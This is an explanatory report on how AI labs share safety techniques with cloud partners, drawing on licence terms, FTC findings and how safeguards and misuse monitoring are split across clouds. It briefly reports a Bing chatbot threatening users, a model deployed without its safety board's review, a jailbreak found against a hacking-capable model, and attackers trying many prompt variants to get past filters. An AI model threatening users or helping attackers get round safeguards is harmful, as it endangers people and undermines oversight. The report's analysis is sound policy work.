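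Labs that want to avoid the same problem could share a safety technique while leaving each firm free to deploy it first, improve it or buy a better one elsewhere. The danger comes from additional promises, such as a common date for introducing a safeguard or a limit on what the labs will pay independent developers. This lesson applies to AI better than most because it does not depend on patents or the pace of technological change. It applies mainly to protections that customers do not value much, such as a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, because most of the benefit goes to people who never use the model.

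### Giving a safety device away

Advocates of sharing often prefer another example from the car industry. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed to restrain the chest and hips. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* credits the company's decision to waive its patent rights with saving an estimated one million lives or more. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* calls the patent an "open patent", on which Volvo sought no royalties or fees.

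The evidence for what Volvo licensed is thin. It consists mainly of the company's own statements and motoring articles that give the same account, rather than a published licence or a list of carmakers that relied on one. "Open patent" is not a precise legal term, so Volvo may have granted free licences to anyone who asked, or it may only have chosen not to sue. A binding licence would have been much safer than an informal promise for a competitor deciding whether to redesign its cars.

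The dates also make it hard to credit the waiver with rapid adoption. The American patent was granted only in 1962, so Volvo had none to enforce there before then. SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* reports that Volvo brought the belt to the American market by 1963, and that seat belts became standard in all new American cars from 1968. A federal safety standard requiring belts took effect that year. The 1968 date refers to seat belts in general, not Volvo's design. Free access may have made the requirement cheaper to meet, but it did not lead every American carmaker to fit belts beforehand.

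Volvo may not have given up much by sharing its seat belt design. CAR's *Volvo celebrates golden anniversary* notes that others had already tried belts across the lap and torso. If a competitor could have developed an acceptable alternative, Volvo would have earned little by refusing to license its own, as Arora and Fosfuri's model would predict.

A seat belt is also unusually easy to copy, because an engineer can buy a car, take the belt apart and see how it works. Waiving a patent would do much less to spread a training method, because a competitor cannot see the method in the finished model.

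### Keeping crash data private

*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) mentions the seat belt as a precedent for sharing data on crashes and near-crashes involving autonomous vehicles. Companies developing these vehicles rarely share more of this data than regulators require. To find out why, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees included engineers, researchers and managers at carmakers and specialised technology firms, and three had academic affiliations.

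All of them saw benefits in sharing. One complained about the number of autonomous cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to "collect the same data over and over". They did not regard privacy or technical difficulties as the main obstacle, since companies already blur faces and can handle large amounts of data. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy is sometimes an excuse.

The interviewees worried more about what the data would reveal. To find dangerous events in a huge set of recordings, a company must first decide what counts as dangerous. One engineer's team looked for a person lying on the ground, because cyclists and motorcyclists often end up there after a collision. A competitor that received the team's labelled data could learn this rule without doing the work to develop it. The data might also reveal how the company designs its sensors and organises its machine learning,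 where its vehicles tend to fail, and who might be legally liable for a crash.

Preparing such data is expensive too. One interviewee described an in-house labelling department of 600 to 700 people. Interviewees accepted that road safety is a public good, but they regarded the knowledge of how to achieve it as a competitive asset belonging to their companies. One said "the data is the new gold". None of them reported using outside crash data to design vehicles.

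This is direct evidence of safety hoarding, but the sample is small. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, which may have favoured people comfortable discussing company practices. All the interviews reflect a Western point of view. They also record only what employees believe, so they don't establish what employers would do if a law or a payment changed the incentives.

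AI labs' records of successful jailbreaks and other failures are closely equivalent to crash data. Competitors could learn from them where a safeguard is weak, how the lab defines harmful behaviour and which problems it is working on. But labs may have less commercial reason to keep some safety techniques secret. Safety is a large part of what autonomous vehicle companies compete on, because a vehicle that drives dangerously is hardly a viable product. Customers of an AI lab will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but many have no reason to pay for one that refuses to help with weapons. Labs should therefore be more likely to keep secret their methods for making models reliable than their methods for preventing misuse, unless the latter need secrecy to stay effective.

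The interviewees were more open to arrangements that keep the underlying data private. One company was working on federated learning, in which several firms train a shared model on their own data without handing the data over. Several interviewees preferred sharing with universities, which could improve a company's reputation without helping a competitor as directly. Sandhaus and colleagues also recommend looking at laws that have encouraged sharing in other fields, such as a 2015 US law that gave firms legal protection for exchanging information about cybersecurity threats.

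They also propose a common simulator in which companies could test their vehicles in dangerous situations. Each company would contribute what it had learned about them but keep its recordings and software to itself. AI labs could do something similar by turning private records of failures into shared tests. Other labs would learn from these tests which failures to look for, but they would still need their own way to fix them.

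## What the licence and cloud contracts say

AI firms' own contracts are more direct evidence than crash data or transistor patents, but most are private. Microsoft and OpenAI have announced the main terms of their agreement in short posts. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) read internal documents from three partnerships in 2024, and Anthropic filed some of its contracts in October 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public. These sources show much of what a cloud partner is allowed to receive from a lab, and a little about what other firms are allowed to receive.

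### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement from 2019 to 2025

The first agreement was mostly about computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), and became its exclusive cloud provider. This exclusivity required OpenAI to rent its computers from Microsoft but did not stop it from sharing its methods with other firms. A restriction on sharing came a year later, with the exclusive licence for GPT-3.

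The computing deal still led the two firms' engineers to work closely together. OpenAI had to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way 17 months later. The two firms also worked together to build a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use.

Microsoft and OpenAI extended their partnership in January 2023. Microsoft announced that its cloud service, Azure, would run all of OpenAI's workloads, including research, so even safety experiments that OpenAI never meant to publish would run on Microsoft's machines. But renting out a machine does not entitle the owner to study what a customer does with it, so Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods depended on its other rights. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to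 continue the innovation", as well as the people, the computing power and the data. OpenAI's board had just dismissed its own chief executive, and Nadella had customers to reassure. His remark is therefore better evidence that Microsoft's rights were broad than that it could have continued the work without OpenAI's researchers.

Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. When it gave up the seat, a spokesperson promised regular meetings with stakeholders to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". This is one of the few explicit references to safety in the public record of these partnerships, but it does not give stakeholders a right to any particular technique.

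The October 2025 agreement dealt specifically with research methods. OpenAI was turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and Microsoft ended up with about 27 per cent of it. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), and that OpenAI's API would stay exclusive to Azure, until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a person (Fortune, 2025). Previously, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. The new agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration.

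OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not define that phrase. The guardrails might be protections that OpenAI has to supply with the model, in which case the contract would transfer safeguards from OpenAI to Microsoft. They might equally be conditions on how Microsoft uses the model, in which case Microsoft might have to build the protections itself.

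The agreement also eased some restrictions on both companies. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It lost its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could develop some products with third parties, but any sold through an API had to stay on Azure. It could also release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. For outsiders, this last permission matters most, because they can study such a model without a deal with either company.

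### What counts as research IP

OpenAI defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". The category also includes models intended only for research or internal use. It excludes model architecture (the design of the network), weights, inference code (which runs the model), fine-tuning code (which trains an existing model further to change its behaviour) and data centre technology. Microsoft would have rights to research IP until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

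Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these excluded items. The earlier end date applies only to research IP. The excluded items probably follow the 2032 date for models and products, although OpenAI did not give a separate date for them.

Most unpublished safety techniques are methods, so they fall under the shorter period. If the panel verified AGI in 2028, the October terms would let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's newest models for about four more years, but Microsoft would lose its right to the confidential methods behind them. Microsoft would then have less access to OpenAI's ways of controlling the models just as they had become far more capable. The announcement leaves open whether Microsoft would have to stop using methods its engineers had already learned.

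Until the rights end, Microsoft may use what it learns to compete. Limits on computing power apply if it uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI, but OpenAI described those limits as well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of 2025. Fortune wrote that OpenAI still had to share many of its research techniques and breakthroughs. The definition does not separate safety methods from other methods, so the October terms are good evidence that a partner can have a right to a lab's unpublished safety work.

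### The amendment of April 2026

The October terms lasted six months. When OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies said in a joint statement published by Microsoft that these changed nothing between them. But on 27 April 2026 they amended the agreement. Microsoft announced that its licence to OpenAI's IP for "models and products" would continue through 2032 but become non-exclusive, and that OpenAI could serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products ship there first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

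Microsoft also stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reported that OpenAI would still pay Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. Those payments no longer depend on when AGI arrives.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same terms in April, and neither mentioned research IP. Microsoft's right to it may have continued, since an amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change. The phrase in the April terms, "models and products", is also the one OpenAI used in October for the longer-lasting of Microsoft's two sets of rights, so the companies may have been describing only that set.

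But they also presented the amendment as a simplification. They had already removed AGI from the revenue terms, so they may have dropped the research clause that depended on AGI, or merged that clause into the wider licence. The October and April announcements do not settle whether the clause still applies, though the reading that it does needs fewer assumptions.

It is also unclear whether "non-exclusive" covers research IP. In October OpenAI called Microsoft's IP rights exclusive without distinguishing between kinds of IP. In April the companies made a licence for models and products non-exclusive. If the research right survived separately, it might still be exclusive. OpenAI could then sell its models through Google but not license an unpublished safety method to it.

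### Applying the terms to four invented items

Suppose OpenAI has developed a recipe for training models to resist jailbreaks. Suppose it also has the fine-tuning code that implements the recipe, the weights of a safety filter that blocks the attacks the training misses, and a published paper about the work. The table applies the announced terms to each of these. The full contract may contain definitions that would change some of the answers.

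| Item | Does Microsoft have a right to it? | Could OpenAI now license it to another firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished training recipe | Yes under the October 2025 terms, until verified AGI or through 2030; unclear since April 2026 | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning code | Yes, probably through 2032 | Probably |
| Weights of a safety filter | Yes, probably through 2032, if the filter is part of a product | Yes, if the filter is part of a product |
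| Published paper | Needs none to read it and use the ideas | Other firms need no licence either, unless OpenAI has a patent |

The *training recipe* is the clearest example of research IP. It might specify which attacks to train on, in what order, and how heavily to penalise a bad answer. A rival would find it the hardest item to get any other way, and the April announcement is least helpful on it.

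The fine-tuning code falls outside research IP, but an engineer who reads it can reconstruct much of the fine-tuning method. If Microsoft keeps the code through 2032, the earlier end date for methods may have little practical effect. OpenAI could limit what the code reveals by keeping the important settings in a separate file and treating that file as a confidential method. The announcements contain no rule for distinguishing code from methods.

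How the licence treats the *safety filter* depends on how OpenAI uses it. Model weights are outside research IP, so a filter that ships with a product should reach Microsoft under the longer licence, and since April OpenAI can license it to others too. A filter that OpenAI uses only to monitor its own researchers' models looks more like a model "intended for internal deployment", which counts as research IP. The same weights could therefore change category when OpenAI puts them into a product. Even with a right to the weights, Microsoft would not necessarily get the examples that OpenAI used to train the filter. Neither category lists training data, the human rankings used in RLHF, private test questions or records of successful attacks.

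The published paper is no longer confidential, so it is not research IP. Microsoft's only advantage is that it could have asked for the method before publication, when it was still research IP. The companies have not announced any term that requires Microsoft's consent to publish. A private one could exist, though none stopped OpenAI from publishing its paper on RLHF.

The table also covers only rights, and the dispute over o1 suggests that a firm with such rights does not always get an explanation. A right to "methods" is particularly hard to enforce, because a firm cannot complain about not receiving a method it does not know exists.

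### What FTC staff found inside three partnerships

The FTC's study comes closer to describing what partners handed over. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to produce their partnership agreements, including any side letters, and to explain their strategic reasons for them. It also demanded senior managers' documents since January 2022 on exclusivity and privileged access. None of its five requests specifically concerned safety research. FTC staff said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law.

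The published version is heavily redacted, with names, figures and parts of sentences blacked out. Staff combined or anonymised much of the remaining information to protect trade secrets. Findings typically refer to "at least one partnership", so readers cannot tell whether two findings concern the same pair of firms.

FTC staff concluded that the partnerships would give cloud providers direct access to model specifications, development methods and the processes for testing and deploying models. Their example of a specification is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The testing processes may well include safety tests, but staff did not say which kinds of tests they meant. Early in one partnership, the cloud provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the possible collaborations. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training and comes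 before most safety training, so this example concerns capability.

The providers also wanted different things from their partnerships. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn how to develop frontier models until its own were competitive. At another, executives agreed that it made little sense to pay for generative AI twice when they had already invested in a partner. A provider that wants to learn to build its own models has good reason to ask how its partner's safety training works, while one that wants to avoid paying twice may be content to receive a finished model.

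One respondent called seconded staff "the primary vehicle" for transfer. In at least one partnership, they could join teams at the other company, develop products with them and spend most of their time there. According to one document, a firm hoped its partner's senior engineers and data scientists would provide faster responses from models, better fine-tuning, support for training and research on new architectures. Only the fine-tuning clearly overlaps with safety training. Expertise also moved in the other direction, as labs got help from the cloud providers' engineers on problems with their platforms.

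Training on a partner's outputs requires no explanation from the partner. One provider planned to do this, expecting to speed up its development and learn the value of high-quality training data. Another wanted direct access to its partner's data. If the partner's model has learned to refuse dangerous requests, the provider's model may pick up some of those refusals, but the provider could just as easily leave them out of the training data.

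Some terms governed when models could be released. At least one partnership effectively required the lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those on its own API. The lab could not launch a new model on its own API first or reserve a substantially better one for its own customers. One provider wrote that it had sought parity in launch dates, features, technical support, terms of service, regional availability and price. Under parity, any improvement in a model's safety training should reach the partner's cloud at the same time as the lab's own service. Whether parity also covers a filter outside the model depends on how the contract defines a feature.

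The most important finding for outsiders, which staff stated in a single sentence, is that multiple partnerships restricted or set conditions on the lab's ability to share "accrued benefits" with other cloud providers or companies. The published text does not define the term. It could cover discounted computing, improvements from joint work on chips, or a safety technique that the two firms developed together. In the last case, a lab would need to check its contract before giving the technique to a rival. The study contains no example of a lab that held back a safety technique because of such a restriction.

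### What regulators made of the exchanges

In section 5.3 of the study, staff considered whether cloud providers could use this information to compete with their partners. They wrote that the firms shared AI models, development methods, confidential work on chip design, and suggestions for improving products such as storage and networking. The firms shared methods through model-sharing agreements and employee exchanges, and also communicated through ordinary emails and meetings. One provider feared that if it waited for its own models to mature, it would miss the chance to develop the IP needed to "build, operate, and secure" AI applications. At least one provider therefore counted security among its reasons for having a partner.

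The same section describes a reason for labs to be less open. One company described the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research, and one provider noted that its partner still saw it as a competitive threat. A lab with that fear might hand over its models, as the contract requires, but explain as little as possible about its methods, including its safety methods.

Section 5.3 is weaker evidence than the earlier parts of the study. Staff saw documents showing that sensitive financial and business information went regularly to at least one provider. But they wrote mostly about how providers "could" or "may" use technical knowledge in competing products, and they did not publicly identify a model that a provider had built with its partner's methods.

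Two of the FTC's five commissioners would not endorse this part of the study. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak, joined by Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, welcomed the study as a more detailed account of the partnerships than the public had had before, but dissented from all of section 5. Her statement is short, and the reasons are mainly in a separate one by Ferguson. Her statement does not dispute the staff's description of the contracts in section 4, so the findings on methods, secondments and parity are firmer than the warnings about their effects.

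Holyoak also suggested that future work examine whether agreements between these companies impose terms or design requirements that change what consumers see. The commissioner worried that such terms might restrict speech. The same kind of clause could also spread a safeguard, for example if a cloud provider required every lab on its platform to block certain requests, but FTC staff had not looked for one.

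The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships as possible mergers and took none of them further. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell outside its powers because the firms' UK business was too small to meet the legal thresholds. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control of it. These decisions concerned only jurisdiction, so the CMA did not rule on whether the partnerships harmed competition. It did assess the effect on competition of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, and cleared that deal in September 2024. It treated the deal as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company, because the team and its know-how, together with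 a licence, amounted to part of a business.

### Anthropic's three clouds

Anthropic never tied itself to one cloud in the way OpenAI did. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that Claude was the first frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms, and that Amazon remained its "primary cloud provider and training partner". The training partnership matters more for the spread of techniques, because Amazon designs its own AI chips and Anthropic works with its chip engineers to improve them. Those engineers have to learn something about how Anthropic trains its models, though probably more about the demands on the hardware than about what makes Claude refuse a request.

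In 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. In April 2026 it committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. The minimum payments in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the investment terms come from *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

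| Cloud provider | Minimum that Anthropic must pay for computing | Investment terms in the exhibits |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Funding depends on computing capacity; stake capped at 12 per cent |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | No financing agreement on Rijo's list |

Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the computers. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), it can end each contract if the supplier fails to fix a material breach, and can drop parts of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft does not deliver. Commitments this large make it expensive to leave a provider, but on their face they do not stop Anthropic from sharing a technique with anyone.

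The investments give the partners little formal control either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". Holders cannot use this stock to demand Anthropic's methods or to stop the company from publishing them, so any right to see its research would have to come from a contract.

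The filing does not show whether such a right exists. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits, which Rijo grouped by type. They include five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, a chip lease, two office leases, equity plans and the company's charter documents. One exhibit creates stock that employees lose if they join a rival, which could limit how freely know-how moves between firms. None of Rijo's categories is a technology licence to a cloud provider. But a financing agreement could still contain an IP clause, and Anthropic might hold a licence contract that it did not have to file.

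Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. US securities rules let a company omit information from an exhibit if it treats the information as private or confidential and not material to investors. The omissions Rijo identified are commercial: the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's, and several prices at which funding converts into shares. The rules could also allow a company to omit a term about access to safety research, since investors might reasonably regard it as immaterial.

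Partners' filings do little to fill the gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with the other firms' 2026 filings and counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Each side named the other in only four of these, none of which involved Google or Microsoft. There is even less information on record for OpenAI because it has no public filing of its own.

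Three competing clouds sell Claude, so no provider has exclusive distribution. But the public documents don't show how much each provider knows about Anthropic's safety methods. Amazon could have detailed access while Microsoft has none, or all three could know equally little. Anthropic's arrangements are therefore a weaker test of how exclusivity affects the spread of safety techniques than they seem.

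### Firms outside the partnerships

Only three of the known terms matter to a rival with no partnership: the exclusivity for models and products that ended in April, any limit on sharing "accrued benefits", and OpenAI's permission to release open-weight models. None of the announced terms requires a lab to share a safety technique with anyone but its partner.

Contracts are also a poor guide to a lab's own choices, because a lab can keep a technique from competitors just by not publishing it. The end of Microsoft's exclusivity should help show whether it was stopping OpenAI from licensing its methods to others. OpenAI has since announced deals with Amazon and Google to sell its models, but not to license its methods. This is not yet a fair test, because only a few months have passed and Microsoft's research rights may still be exclusive.

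Rival labs now share partners. The Next Web reported that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI two months before it expanded its deal with Anthropic. If both labs sent engineers to work with Amazon, a safety technique could pass from one lab to the other without an agreement between them. Amazon would more likely keep the teams apart, because each lab would probably insist on confidentiality.

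The FTC's documents cannot show which of these happens, because they end in September 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic shared a cloud partner. FTC staff also sent no orders to firms outside the three partnerships. Staff acknowledged that measuring the partners' advantage would require knowing what information other cloud providers could already get.

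## How safeguards work when a model is sold through a partner's cloud

The contracts leave open how much Amazon, Google and Microsoft know about the safety methods behind the models they sell. The three companies' instructions to customers give more information on the narrower question of which firm filters a request, stores it and acts on misuse. Sales through cloud providers' marketplaces made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which took the figures from Anthropic's share prospectus. The 2026 share comes to about $7.8 billion.

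### One request on Amazon Bedrock

A software company might use Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from several developers, to send a request to Claude Fable 5.1. Fable is the public version of Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners because of the model's skill at hacking.

Under AWS's *Data retention* rules, the company must first change a setting to let AWS, Amazon's cloud division, store its Fable requests and the answers for human review. If the company has forbidden storage, Bedrock returns an error. Anthropic, not AWS, decides which customers get an exception.

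Amazon adds some safeguards of its own. Customers can switch on Guardrails, a set of filters that AWS News Feed (2026) lists among Bedrock's features. AWS also scans images for child sexual abuse material and, if it finds any, may block the request and report it.

Anthropic supplies the safeguards that matter most for requests such as how to build a weapon. Its safety training is part of the model's weights, so it is present on any cloud that runs the model. Anthropic also adds classifiers, which are filters that detect harmful requests. AWS (2026) described Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5, but without these classifiers. When Fable 5 launched in June, harmful requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and AWS charged the customer Opus prices.

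AWS stores everything sent to and from Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Automated systems search the stored data for misuse, and AWS staff may read anything a classifier flags. Anthropic does not receive the data. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer with questions, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or fails to reply.

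Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy also applies the company's usage rules, classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic for its most capable models, on every platform. Neither Anthropic's rules nor Amazon's explain how Anthropic would identify an abusive Bedrock customer without seeing the data.

Since the requests stay inside AWS, Anthropic's classifiers presumably run there too. Amazon can therefore protect its customers' traffic with filters it did not build and may have no right to study.

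### The same request on Google's and Microsoft's clouds

Google Cloud and Microsoft divide the work differently. The table compares what happens to a Fable request on each cloud. It draws on the AWS rules, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a guide to Claude on Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock.

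| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Amazon | Google | Anthropic |
| Where the stored data sits | AWS | Google Cloud | Anthropic's infrastructure |
| Who may read flagged requests | AWS staff | Google staff, possibly Anthropic | Anthropic's reviewers |
| Who can suspend the customer | AWS | Google | Anthropic; Microsoft also controls the Azure account |

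Anthropic's part in the Google arrangement is unclear because the two firms' documents seem to conflict. Google requires customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's monitoring tools run inside Google's cloud, and Google says that model developers deploy their own tools. Or the requirement may be left over from the launch terms, since Google's rules already contained it in August.

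Microsoft has the smallest role in protecting Claude. It can host some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on its own infrastructure, but requests to Fable go to Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft describes Anthropic as the service's operator and the processor of customers' data. Microsoft's Foundry platform does not support automatic server-side fallback to another model, so customers have to program it themselves.

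This division is specific to Claude. For many other developers' models, Microsoft processes the data and does not share prompts with the developer. With OpenAI's models, to which it has broad licence rights, Microsoft uses its own systems and staff to look for harmful content and misuse. A cloud provider's experience of running safeguards can therefore vary widely between labs.

### Bing and the Deployment Safety Board

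An earlier case shows the risk of giving a partner a model without settling who must approve its use. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. Microsoft connected the model to search and decided when to release the chatbot. In long conversations the chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft soon limited the length of chats. A few months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing the product without more training.

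Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. But in late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. When The New York Times reported this in 2024, Microsoft first disputed it and then confirmed it.

The test came up again in 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft deployed the model in India before the board had evaluated it, according to the TechCrunch report *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

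OpenAI's own leaders may have avoided the board as well. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from review, according to AI Directory. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Neither claim settles the matter, because one comes from a former colleague of Altman's and the other from an opposing lawyer. If they are right, the partnership was not the only reason that models missed their review.

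Getting access to GPT-4 clearly did not lead Microsoft to adopt OpenAI's safety practice. A partner that holds a model's weights can run it before anyone has finished testing it, and a joint board can prevent this only if both companies submit their models. The case is less informative about safety techniques, because the public accounts do not establish whether OpenAI had better safety training ready that Microsoft chose not to wait for, or was still developing it.

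Anthropic's current arrangements give cloud providers less opportunity to skip a safeguard. Its rules for Fable apply wherever the model is sold, and Anthropic runs the model itself on Microsoft's cloud.

### Amazon's warning about Fable

In June 2026 a cloud provider tested a lab's safeguards and reported the result to the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides.

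Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that they thought could help with a cyberattack, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models.

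On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw its models. That evening the Commerce Department imposed an export control that required Anthropic to get official approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had no effective way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

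The government lifted the controls on 30 June, less than three weeks after they took effect (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). According to CyberScoop, Anthropic had agreed with the Commerce Department to add new guardrails and classifiers.

The severity of the weakness is still disputed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the findings minor and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce them without a jailbreak. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's report and told the news site Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Moussouris is a well-informed critic, but Anthropic shared the report with her.

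Accounts of the warning also differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official described hours of talks early on 12 June, in which the administration tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. with a deadline and no details of the threat. Axios also reported that at least five companies besides Amazon had called senior officials with concerns.

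Observers disagree about why Amazon went to the government. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) offers the charitable explanation that Amazon was unnerved by what it saw and wanted officials to know. Amazon had a lot to lose from hurting Anthropic, which accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. But Amazon also sells competing models. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Another analyst, Dion Hinchcliffe, argued that Amazon is losing the race between frontier labs, so a setback for the leader does it little harm. Amazon said only that governments often consult it on security risks.

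Two details support the charitable explanation: Amazon told Anthropic about the problem, and Jassy talked about every lab's models. However, the account of Jassy's calls comes from people familiar with Amazon.

Whatever Amazon intended, labs now have a reason to be careful about what they show a cloud provider. A provider that learns more about a safeguard can find more of its weaknesses, and the lab may not be able to keep those findings private while it works on a fix. The episode also led to some cooperation. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it does so, how easily an attacker could turn it into a weapon and how easy it is to discover. This would help firms agree on which weaknesses are urgent.

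### Monitoring customers who want nothing kept

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through, or spread an espionage campaign over many accounts. A filter that checks one request at a time and then discards it can miss both. From Fable 5 onward, Anthropic therefore required that requests and answers be stored for 30 days on every platform.

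This conflicted with zero data retention, under which neither the lab nor the cloud provider keeps a customer's data. The change was largest on Amazon's cloud. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. At launch, customers who wanted Fable had to share their data with Anthropic, whose staff could review it.

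Even Microsoft, which sells Claude, limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the data retention terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Many customers in regulated industries also found the retention requirement difficult. They would have had to rewrite contracts and tell their own customers that another firm was holding their data. Some held legal or medical material that only their own trained staff were allowed to read.

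Anthropic acknowledged in June that the storage rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Its prospectus also discusses the problem, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz counts the rule among the reasons for slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular Claude models and a strong rival from OpenAI, so it is unknown how much the storage rule alone slowed growth. But a lab that gets almost half its revenue through cloud marketplaces cannot easily ignore customers who chose those clouds partly to keep their data there.

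By late October, AWS had stopped sending the data to Anthropic and had taken over storage and human review. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a further step, developed with more than 100 customers and the three cloud providers. A customer can keep the stored data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the data for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff.

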